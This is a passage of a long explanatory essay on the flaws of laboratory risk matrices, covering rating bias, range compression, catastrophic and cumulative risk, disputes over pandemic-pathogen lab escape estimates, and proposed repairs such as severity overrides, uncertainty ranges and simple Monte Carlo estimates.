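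In calibration training, assessors estimate the chances of events whose outcomes they will later learn, then compare their estimates with what happened. Serious accidents are too rare for this, but laboratories have plenty of torn gloves, broken flasks and hood alarms. If an assessor rates 20 such events as "possible", meaning 10 to 50%, about 2 to 10 should happen. If only one does, the assessor is probably rating too high. Reflection alone doesn't provide this kind of correction. But skill at predicting torn gloves may not carry over to predicting explosions, and the training can't teach assessors how much a death should matter.

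An easier step is for assessors to write down their ratings separately before discussing them. Julian Talbot says that matrices help keep people on track in a facilitated risk workshop, which is useful, but if the workshop starts with the professor's opinion, it may produce one rating and no record that anyone doubted it. Independent ratings show where people disagree, so the group can find out whether the student and the safety officer have different views of the hood or pictured different accidents. If they still disagree, the approver should see both ratings, because an average of "rare" and "likely" would suggest that someone thought the accident was "possible" when nobody did.

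### When a low rating is convenient

A high rating can mean delay, new equipment or outside approval, so a researcher who wants to run the experiment has a reason to choose a lower band. The temptation is probably greatest with residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. The researcher has chosen those controls, hopes they are enough and rarely has any measurement of how much they help.

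Suppose a student rates the likelihood as "possible" before controls and "rare" afterwards. To bring the chance below 10%, the controls have to cut it by just over a sixth if it started at 12%, but by more than three quarters if it started at 40%. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the approver can't tell how large a reduction the student is claiming. Writing the estimated chance next to each band would show this.

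The student doesn't have to lie to get a low rating, either. In the carbon monoxide example, considering one run instead of a whole doctorate lowers the rating from high to low, and so does listing ten failures separately. Each choice is defensible. A student impatient to start may find the more convenient choice more reasonable without noticing why.

Procedures differ in how well they guard against this. At the University of Notre Dame, the researcher and the principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, decide whether the risk is acceptable before a test run. The university advises them to consult their peers and review accident data, but both presumably want the results. At Drexel University, the safety office gives final approval, which is a stronger check, although the office starts from the laboratory's own ratings.

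Pickering and Talbot both warn that people may manipulate their ratings, but neither reports how often this happens. Pickering writes that matrices may promote "reverse engineering", in which people change the likelihood or consequence to get the score they want, and credits the point to Gadd and colleagues, who wrote about pitfalls in British risk assessments. Talbot, who defends matrices, concedes that "individuals with an agenda" can use them to generate misleading ratings.

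Consequence ratings in Smith's industrial data were too high, so the bias there is partly in the opposite direction. Pickering suggests that people with a personal interest in the outcome tend to exaggerate losses. A safety manager who wants money for a new hood, or who would take the blame for an accident, may well prefer a high rating. So incentives could raise or lower ratings, depending on who fills in the form.

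The scores alone can't show whether researchers shade their ratings downward. At Drexel, work that scores above 4 can't begin, so a cluster of forms at 3 and 4 could mean that researchers understated the risk or that they added controls until the work was allowed to start. A better test would be to have the same experiments, with the same controls, rated by assessors who have no stake in the work and don't know the limit. If the researchers' residual risk ratings were consistently lower, that would be evidence of shading, although their greater familiarity with the procedure could also explain some of the gap.

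The same arrangement could be a remedy, with a person from another laboratory rating the residual risk before seeing the researcher's figure. Pickering proposes putting less effort into rating and more into control. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has published guidance in which people identify hazards and then simply decide what to do about them, and Swedish guidance from the 1980s kept detailed assessment mostly for cases with no obvious control. The student gains less from a low rating if the laboratory has to install a gas alarm regardless.

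### Misreading a finished matrix

Even when everyone agrees on the ratings, people may draw the wrong conclusions from them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments in which members of the British public saw hypothetical flood risks on a five-by-five grid. Floods in each likelihood band were about five times as likely as those in the band below.

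In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew with the risk, or a short paragraph of text. They did well on simple tasks such as finding the likelihood of a risk, with average scores between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on comparisons, such as deciding which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. On these, people who saw the ordinary matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18 and people who read the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only people who saw the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than those who read the text, by about half a question.

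The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the numbers on the axes. Some people saw bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each band was five times the one before. The average comparison score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the larger ones. People could read some of the answers directly from the larger labels, but the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out. Moving the explanation of the bands from a separate key onto the axes made no significant difference overall.

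This is good evidence that labels such as 1 to 5 mislead people when the bands grow by multiplication. It is less clear how much the change would help a safety officer. Few participants in the first experiment had used matrices before, and the format made no detectable difference to those who had, though there may have been too few to detect one. Even with the best combination of designs, participants in the second experiment averaged only 11 out of 18. The new labels also suit only matrices whose bands grow by a fixed multiple, and the American Chemical Society's likelihood bands don't.

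The participants also slightly preferred reducing impact to reducing likelihood. In the first experiment, when both options cost the same and moved the risk by one band, they chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time. The shape of the cells did not significantly affect this preference.

Colour also biases how people read a matrix. In *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu summarize the Winton Centre's studies of coloured cells, which found the bias described earlier towards moving risks across a colour boundary. The team compared the usual design of one colour per cell with one that allowed several colours in a cell. They recommend leaving colour out when a matrix is meant to inform people rather than persuade them. A laboratory that uses red to stop an experiment wants the matrix to do both, so it could remove the colours while people compare controls and put them back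 for the approval decision.

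## Why do matrices handle rare catastrophic outcomes badly?

Every matrix has a lowest likelihood band and a highest severity band, and a rare catastrophe usually lies beyond both. The assessor has to round the likelihood up and the severity down, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### Off the end of both axes

The American Chemical Society's scale, as noted earlier, has no band between 0% and 1%. An assessor who enters a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death as "rare" puts it beside a 1-in-10 chance, which is a thousand times as large. The top severity band, meanwhile, has the same value for one death as for a million. Some invented accidents show the result:

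| Accident | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Linear table | Weighted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas leak, poor hood | 9% | 1 | 0.09 | 4 Low | 20 High |
| Toxic gas leak, excellent hood | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 4 Low | 20 High |
| Explosion that destroys the building | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 4 Low | 20 High |
| Escaped virus | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 4 Low | 20 High |

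The expected loss from the escaped virus is a million times that from the leak in the excellent hood, which is an extreme case of range compression. The weighted table at least sends all four experiments for oversight, but the ratings don't help reviewers find the one that could kill people outside the building.

Without separate bands for very low probabilities, a matrix also hides the benefit of good controls. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulated infections led to an outbreak of at least 50 people. Testing staff once a week cut this to between 20% and 30%, depending on the quality of the test and how quickly the laboratory isolated infected staff. If a worker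 has a 0.2% chance of infection each year, weekly testing lowers the yearly chance of an outbreak from about 0.08% to between 0.04% and 0.06%. That is a large benefit for a swab a week, but the outbreak stays in the "rare" band with or without testing.

Adding lower probability bands would help, as long as assessors can tell them apart. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities between 0 and about 5% as zero. Someone who does that has little sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

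### From a spill to an epidemic

Many dangerous experiments have a whole range of possible outcomes. Suppose a laboratory grows an influenza virus, with these made-up chances for one year:

| Outcome | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Linear table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill inside the safety cabinet | 60% | 0 | 0 | 3 Low |
| A worker catches the virus and dies | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 4 Low |
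| The virus escapes and causes an epidemic | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 4 Low |

The epidemic accounts for 99.9% of the expected deaths. If the form allows only one severity rating and the assessor rates the most likely outcome, the form leaves out nearly all of the risk. Rating the worst outcome doesn't help much, because it also gets a low rating in the linear table.

Giving each outcome its own row keeps the epidemic on the form, but there is no rule for adding the rows' risk levels into a total. Expected losses can be added, even when one outcome leads to another, and here they total 1.001 deaths a year. Twenty low risks could total 1.8 expected deaths if each is a 9% chance of one death, or 0.002 if each is a 1-in-10,000 chance. Making the severity bands cumulative, which fixed the weather warnings, doesn't solve this problem. The chance of "a death or worse" is still about 0.1%, and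 the top band still doesn't show how much worse the outcome could be.

### Small chances over many experiments

Assessors usually use a matrix to rate one experiment at a time, but an institution bears the risk of all of them. The chance of an accident builds up over separate experiments just as it did over repeated runs of the carbon monoxide experiment. With 1,000 independent experiments and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident in each, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though assessors could be correct to rate an accident as rare on every form.

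Real experiments are not fully independent. If they all rely on the same faulty alarm, accidents will tend to happen together. Compared with independent experiments, this makes it less likely that any accident happens but more likely that several do. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases.

Small risks also add up across laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, started from a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker carries an infection out of the building. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. Each laboratory could correctly record 0.2% on its own form, but no form would show the combined risk. Cohen and colleagues point out that biosafety assessments don't always give enough weight to the risk to society, as opposed to the risk to a worker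 or a single laboratory. They count 51 laboratories operating at the highest biosafety level in 2023, and at least several thousand worldwide at the level below.

### What a clean record can show

A laboratory may reply that it has never had an accident. How much this proves depends on the number of runs, and the earlier calculation for 29 and 299 clean runs has a simple general form. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate *p* is the value at which *n* clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance:

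(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

As accidents get rarer, the numbers soon become hopeless:

| Accident rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 50 runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 60 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 600 years |
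| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 60,000 years |

The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Someone who has safely boiled a kettle 300 times can believe the chance of disaster is below 1% because they know how kettles work. The 300 runs add little to that confidence.

The rule also depends on accidents being noticed. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) discusses an example from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed, for the US government, the risks of modifying influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Gryphon knew of no infections among staff at about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. That is about 2,000 laboratory-years, so the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per laboratory per year. Gryphon then guessed that three infections had gone unreported, which happens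 to give the same rate.

Klotz finds it hard to believe that there were no infections. Influenza often causes no symptoms, and a researcher who did fall ill would probably assume they had caught it outside the laboratory. If laboratories notice only one infection in ten, the upper bound rises to 1.5%.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can run a new experiment 30,000 times to see whether it is safe. A claim that the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a billion therefore has to come from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound:

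P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Then:

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the original estimate further would barely change the result. The Department of Defense's lowest example band covers everything below one in a million, so on these numbers a reported probability of one in a billion would not quite justify using that band.

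The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model, that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation.

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, in the model built from that theory or in the calculations. The yield prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test failed because of a bad model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out reactions involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

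#### The particle colliders

The main case in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. An analysis based on this reasoning put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

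Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The extra risk from a possible error would be smaller than the published figure only if the chance of disaster given an error were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw that experts had overlooked in an important safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

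At the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, the main worry was black holes. Giddings and Mangano used three arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

- Any black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they were stable, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't.
- Even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

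Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments together much stronger than a single argument. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But the arguments share authors and some physics, so the true chance is presumably higher.

The paper still concludes that the report should not have been the final safety assessment. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

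*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, although physicists had published no odds. It argues that such a number is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is far larger than the number itself.

#### Objections

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could establish safety. They reply that independent arguments reduce the remaining doubt but can't remove it.

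The formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still makes the overall risk about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety report don't make the experiment more dangerous. Finding one would remove a reason for confidence and return readers to whatever they believed before. Physicists who already thought the disaster absurd would put this chance far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for any value. Their formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate needs more support than one argument can give, but it doesn't produce a reliable replacement estimate.

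### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

The numbers can be far apart in research on dangerous viruses. In 2012, Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and a second group published experiments that made H5N1 avian influenza spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, the US government paused new funding for such work while it assessed the risks.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates a 0.01 to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. It multiplies the infection rate in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest, by a 5 to 60% chance that an infection would spread widely. The infection rate, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, comes from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. The true rate is higher,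 because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at other levels.

The lower death toll appears to be a calculation error. The lowest inputs are a virus that infects 24% of 7 billion people and kills 1% of those infected, which gives about 17 million deaths. The error doesn't change the conclusion.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records and reached a completely different answer. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as less than one per 70,000 people with access per year. He then reduced the risk further for the precautions in his own laboratory and the properties of the virus:

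| Reason | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 times (assumed) |
| Vaccination prevents infection | About 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure prevent infection | 5 times |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 times |
| Quarantine after possible exposure | 100 times |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times |

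Together these reduce the risk by a factor of about three million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. Rozell, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, points out that this is more than twice the age of the universe. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is also tens of millions of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, dispute almost every step. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, not 1/2,044. People with access to a laboratory may rarely work there, and records based on hours worked show about one infection per 100 full-time years. The historical rate already includes many vaccinated workers, so reducing it again for vaccination counts the benefit twice. They also think vaccines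 and drugs would make an infected worker at most 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their most important objection is that several safeguards can fail together. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. The original lab's airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff can't protect people who handle the material elsewhere. And quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. A simulation that Klotz and Sylvester quote put the chance of an escape going completely undetected at 5 to 15%. If quarantine does nothing in 5% of cases and cuts the risk a hundredfold in the rest, it cuts the overall risk about 17-fold.

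*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, however, notes that none of the 11 infections reported to US authorities between 2004 and 2010 killed anyone or spread to another person. Lipsitch and Inglesby also give reasons their own figures may be too high, including that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

The argument about flawed assessments also applies here. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Fouchier's calculation is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01% a year, the low end of his critics' range. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year. If the event would kill 17 million people, that is about 170 expected deaths a year, almost all of them due to the chance that the calculation is wrong.

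Later estimates fell between the two. Klotz used Gryphon's figures for a modified avian influenza virus to estimate a chance of about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory per year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's own range as 0.002% to 0.1% a year for accidents in all such research in the United States. It multiplies that range by eight to include deliberate misuse and other countries.

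These figures rely heavily on Gryphon's work. Its slides in *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), from NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, state that the assessment compared modified viruses with natural ones and did not aim to measure absolute risk. They also state that results in ferrets cannot be translated into a specific rate of spread in human cities.

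Official risk estimates for a single laboratory have also varied widely. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of a foot-and-mouth infection from a planned laboratory in Kansas at about 70% over 50 years, then cut it to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester, who used the higher figure for their own worst case, report that a National Research Council committee blamed the low figure partly on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

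On the American Chemical Society's scale, most of this disagreement disappears:

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic or onward spread | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | His laboratory, one year | Below 1 in 33 billion | Rare |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | One laboratory, one year | 1 in 5.6 million | Rare |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory, one year | 0.01 to 0.1% | Rare |
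| Gryphon | All US research, one year | 0.002 to 0.1% | Rare |
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | Ten laboratories, ten years | 27% | Possible |

Fouchier and his critics could have filled in identical forms for his laboratory, giving it a rating of 4, which is low risk on the linear table. None of their own estimates is reliable, but because they wrote down each factor, a reader can see that much of the dispute is about how well quarantine works and whether anyone would notice an infection. The CDC's warning that its own scoring tool may not suit novel or high-consequence work seems well justified.

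### Should a catastrophe count for more than its expected loss?

A certain death and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths have the same expected loss. People disagree about whether they are equally bad.

The case for weighting deaths in large and small accidents equally is that every death matters as much as any other. If a safety office counted deaths in large accidents double, it would spend its budget on removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, which is one expected death, rather than a hazard with 1.9 expected deaths. More people would die on average as a result.

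The case for giving catastrophes extra weight is that 1,000 deaths at once can do more damage than 1,000 separate ones. Hospitals overflow, and a town or a profession may never recover. If everyone dies, there are no later generations, which Ord and colleagues suggest may be the largest part of the loss. Much of this is an argument for measuring the loss properly, which an expected-loss calculation can do by including overflowing hospitals and future generations. Giving catastrophes still more weight after counting all these losses reflects a preference for avoiding the gamble, which is a value judgement.

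Measured preferences don't settle the matter and may even support the opposite view. Wall describes studies in which how bad a loss feels is proportional to its size raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.7, a loss 1,000 times as large feels only about 126 times as bad, so people would prefer the gamble to the certain death. This may explain why catastrophes get too little attention, but it hardly justifies ignoring them.

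A matrix with no upper limit on its top band goes further, because it gives no weight to any death after the first, which neither side of the debate would defend. Ord and colleagues avoid choosing between the two positions by noting that under both, a catastrophe is at least as bad as its expected loss.

For some experiments, the expected loss alone is enough to cause concern, even when a catastrophe is very unlikely. Klotz puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory per year, so ten laboratories would cause about one pandemic every 560,000 years. He assumes that a pandemic would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll is about 16 deaths per laboratory per year. He remarks that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that death toll.

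*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about risks from AI, discusses the principle that a bigger potential disaster should need a lower probability to justify concern. Critics object that anyone could then stop any experiment by claiming that it has a tiny chance of destroying the world, a problem they call "Pascal's mugging". The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

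Ord and colleagues point out that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it might too, so the two possibilities cancel out. An escaped influenza virus is different because laboratory infections and influenza pandemics have both happened. The difficult cases are those in between, where someone can describe a mechanism but nobody has seen it work. A review committee has to judge how plausible that mechanism is before it can assign a meaningful likelihood rating.

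## Can a matrix be repaired, and what could replace it?

Most defenders of the matrix accept that it has mathematical flaws. They keep it because it is quick, needs no accident statistics, gets people talking about what could go wrong and leaves a record of who accepted which risk. Critics reply that these benefits may come from the discussion rather than the matrix.

### The case for keeping it

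*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) argues that most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix by itself. Talbot wants assessors to add a ranked list of controls, a comparison of costs and benefits, and a precise statement of each risk that names the consequence, what is at risk, the source and the event. For example, "gas leak" is too vague, but "a student collapses because the hood fan fails while carbon monoxide is flowing" is precise enough. He expects independent teams to give similar or even identical ratings when the risks and bands are this clear.

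He does not test that claim. Ball and Watt found that their assessors still disagreed after long reflection. They conclude that matrices for leisure hazards may give an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" and be of little or no benefit. Clearer definitions would probably help in a laboratory, but nobody in this debate has measured how much.

Talbot also says that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. This confuses the uncertainty of the inputs, which limits every method, with the further information that a matrix loses. Cox's result applies even if the assessor knows every probability and loss exactly and could rank the hazards by multiplying the two.

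His best example is a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen. The assessors first rate the risk of a minor injury as very low. After checking the incident reports they raise the likelihood, and they raise the consequence because an internal committee might investigate, which moves the risk up to low. They should fix the pipe at either rating because a plumber costs so little. The assessors can't decide this from the risk level alone, since it leaves out the cost of the repair.

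Laboratory safety practitioners make a similar case. Bauder's *Beyond the Risk Matrix* reports on a workshop by Jonathan Klane, who has directed safety for hundreds of research laboratories. Klane considers the matrix easy to build and good for comparing risks or presenting them to a group, as long as nobody treats the result as exact. He says that safety professionals disagree about ratings, and complains that people can't tell from a rating what to do next.

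The University of Illinois tells its researchers that tools such as the matrix make a subjective step more objective. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) thinks the appearance of objectivity is the problem, and prefers expert judgement because it is openly subjective.

### Does any study show that matrices improve decisions?

Thomas and colleagues looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management and found none. According to JPT, they put the burden of proof on the people who recommend matrices. Krisper goes further and wants to drop matrices altogether. He adds, following the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, that discussing risks can feel like an achievement whether or not it makes anyone safer. (Both sides have something to promote. Krisper's group is developing a quantitative tool, and Talbot helped build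 a platform that produces matrices.)

The two flood experiments by Sutherland and colleagues come closest to a test. In the second, people who saw an ordinary matrix averaged 14.0 out of 24 on all the questions combined, compared with 12.9 for those who read text. This advantage was real but small, and the numbers used as labels mattered more. On the harder comparison questions, people who read text with the labels 1 to 625 and a separate key averaged 10.9 out of 18, while those who saw an ordinary matrix labelled 1 to 5 averaged less than 8.

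Sutherland and Protopopescu report that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the redesigned matrix, whose cells are larger for higher risks. The experiments tested how well the public reads a finished matrix, so they can't show whether filling one in leads a laboratory to safer choices.

### What each repair fixes

Several of the flaws have partial remedies:

| Change | What it fixes | What it leaves |
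|---|---|---|
| Numerical bands with a stated period and no overlaps | People using one word for different chances | Sharp boundaries, and disagreement about the chance itself |
| Extra rows, down to "below 1 in 10,000" | An excellent fume hood tying with a poor one | Little evidence for choosing the lowest row |
| A top severity band split by number of deaths | One death tying with a hundred | Disasters beyond the last column |
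| A severity override | Potentially lethal work passing as low risk | No ranking of the experiments it catches |
| A range instead of a point | The assessor's doubt disappearing | Someone has to decide which end counts |
| A separate rating of the evidence | A guess looking like a measurement | No indication of how wrong the guess might be |

Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, combines the first three in an example grid for accidents that could kill a group of people. Its rows cover likelihoods from 1 in 100 per year down to 1 in 100 million, and its columns cover one death, up to 10, up to 100 and up to 1,000. Each cell gives the required reduction in risk as a power of ten, which at least addresses Klane's complaint about what to do next. The explosion from the previous section, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 people, falls in a cell marked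 4, so the laboratory would have to make it 10,000 times less likely.

Two of the other accidents from that section don't fit on the grid. The gas leak with a poor hood, at 9%, is above the top row, and the escaped virus, with a million deaths, is beyond the last column. Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices* says a matrix is probably inadequate if any accident falls outside its range. It also recommends calibrating the matrix by dividing the risk accepted for a whole facility by the number of possible accidents. If a laboratory accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that a given worker dies, and lists 20 ways it could happen, each gets a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year.

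Calibration accounts for small risks that add up, and it removes the incentive to split one accident into several, because listing twice as many accidents halves the limit for each. But the laboratory has to recalculate the limits whenever it adds an experiment. Primatech also recommends separate matrices for individuals and groups, since a limit on total deaths could still let one technician bear most of the risk.

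Goerlandt and Reniers summarize similar advice from Duijm. He recommends that the risk level never fall as likelihood or severity rises, and that designers use logarithmic scales. He would also replace the cells with a continuous diagram, which removes the boundaries on the axes, although an approval rule would still need a cut-off.

#### Severity overrides

A severity override sends any experiment with a sufficiently severe possible outcome to review, whatever its likelihood rating. The University of Illinois rule described earlier works this way. EMU's *Process Hazards Identification Checklist* uses a list of hazards instead of a severity rating. An EMU researcher who plans to use a carcinogen, an acutely toxic substance or perchloric acid has to contact the chemical hygiene officer, regardless of how likely an accident is.

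Primatech appears to recommend the opposite, that the cell with the highest severity and lowest likelihood should require no further risk reduction. In industrial reviews, teams often give severe accidents the lowest likelihood already, and another safeguard usually lowers only the likelihood. If that cell always required more safeguards, the team could never finish. The two recommendations are compatible if the override requires a review rather than a risk reduction, because a reviewer who agrees that the safeguards are enough can approve the work.

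The threshold for an override still needs to be chosen carefully. Talbot points out that a slip in a kitchen can kill someone who lands badly, so an override for every conceivable death would apply to every activity, and reviewers would start to skim the forms. If the override depends on the worst credible outcome, a researcher can avoid it by rating the severity one band lower. A list of substances that trigger the override is harder to get around, but it leaves out any hazard its author didn't think of.

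#### Ranges and the strength of the evidence

Primatech's *Uncertainty and Subjectivity in Using Risk Matrices* notes that risk is most uncertain for severe, unlikely accidents, which matter most in safety reviews. Duijm suggests drawing a box on the diagram to show the range of both likelihood and severity. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, object that it isn't clear what the edges of the box mean. A form can avoid this by defining the range as one that the assessor thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The form also needs a rule for approval. Basing approval on the upper end of the range would be cautious and would give researchers a reason to collect data that narrow it.

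Two students can write down the same range, one based on 500 logged runs and the other on a hunch. Flage and Aven, two risk researchers, therefore rate the evidence separately. On their scale, uncertainty is low only if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree and the science is well understood. It is high if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, and medium in between. Goerlandt and Reniers found that these definitions overlap, so a case with good data but disagreeing experts could be medium or high.

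Their own version rates data, models, judgements and assumptions one by one, and can do so separately for likelihood and severity. For the carbon monoxide experiment, the evidence on severity is strong because the gas's effects are well known, but the evidence on likelihood is weak if nobody has kept a log of hood failures. Some of the criteria would be awkward in a small laboratory. For example, a judgement counts as strong if more than 75% of peers support it, so one dissenter in a group of four is enough to change the rating.

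Stony Brook University's *Hazard & Risk Evaluation Matrix* (2013) has a simpler rule. If nobody has tested a chemical for a hazard, the researcher must score that hazard 4 or 5 out of 5. The researcher can claim "no evidence" of harm only if a study has found none. This keeps researchers from treating missing data as evidence of safety, which can happen under Drexel University's criteria.

Experts could also write down their estimates before they look at the grid, which costs nothing. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may choose estimates that lead to a lower risk level and less scrutiny from managers.

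### One gas leak, by matrix and by ranges

For people with little time, Rozell recommends either expert judgement or a very simple quantitative estimate, which uses only the most important factors and leaves them as numbers. Take the carbon monoxide experiment from earlier, and the danger that the hood stops while the gas is flowing. All the inputs are illustrative:

| Input | 90% range | Middle value |
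|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that the hood stops while gas is flowing | 2 to 32% | 8% |
| Chance that the student then collapses | 40 to 90% | 60% |
| Chance that a collapse is fatal | 2 to 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the middle values gives 0.08 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0048, or about a 1-in-210 chance of a death per year.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns the three ranges into a range for the answer. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies them and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. With the results sorted from smallest to largest, the 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of a 90% range. (The calculation here assumes that the inputs are independent and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

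The American Chemical Society's what-if table, which Virginia Tech's *Flammable Liquid “What-If” Example* reprints, recommends a normally closed gas valve, which shuts when the power fails. Suppose the laboratory also connects the valve to the hood's airflow, and that it fails to close 1 to 10% of the time. Suppose it then adds a carbon monoxide alarm that fails to get the student out 5 to 20% of the time. The table below compares the Society's two matrices with the ranges, and with a grid of Baybutt's for risks to one person:

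| Controls | Linear table | Weighted table | Baybutt's grid | Chance of death per year | 90% range |
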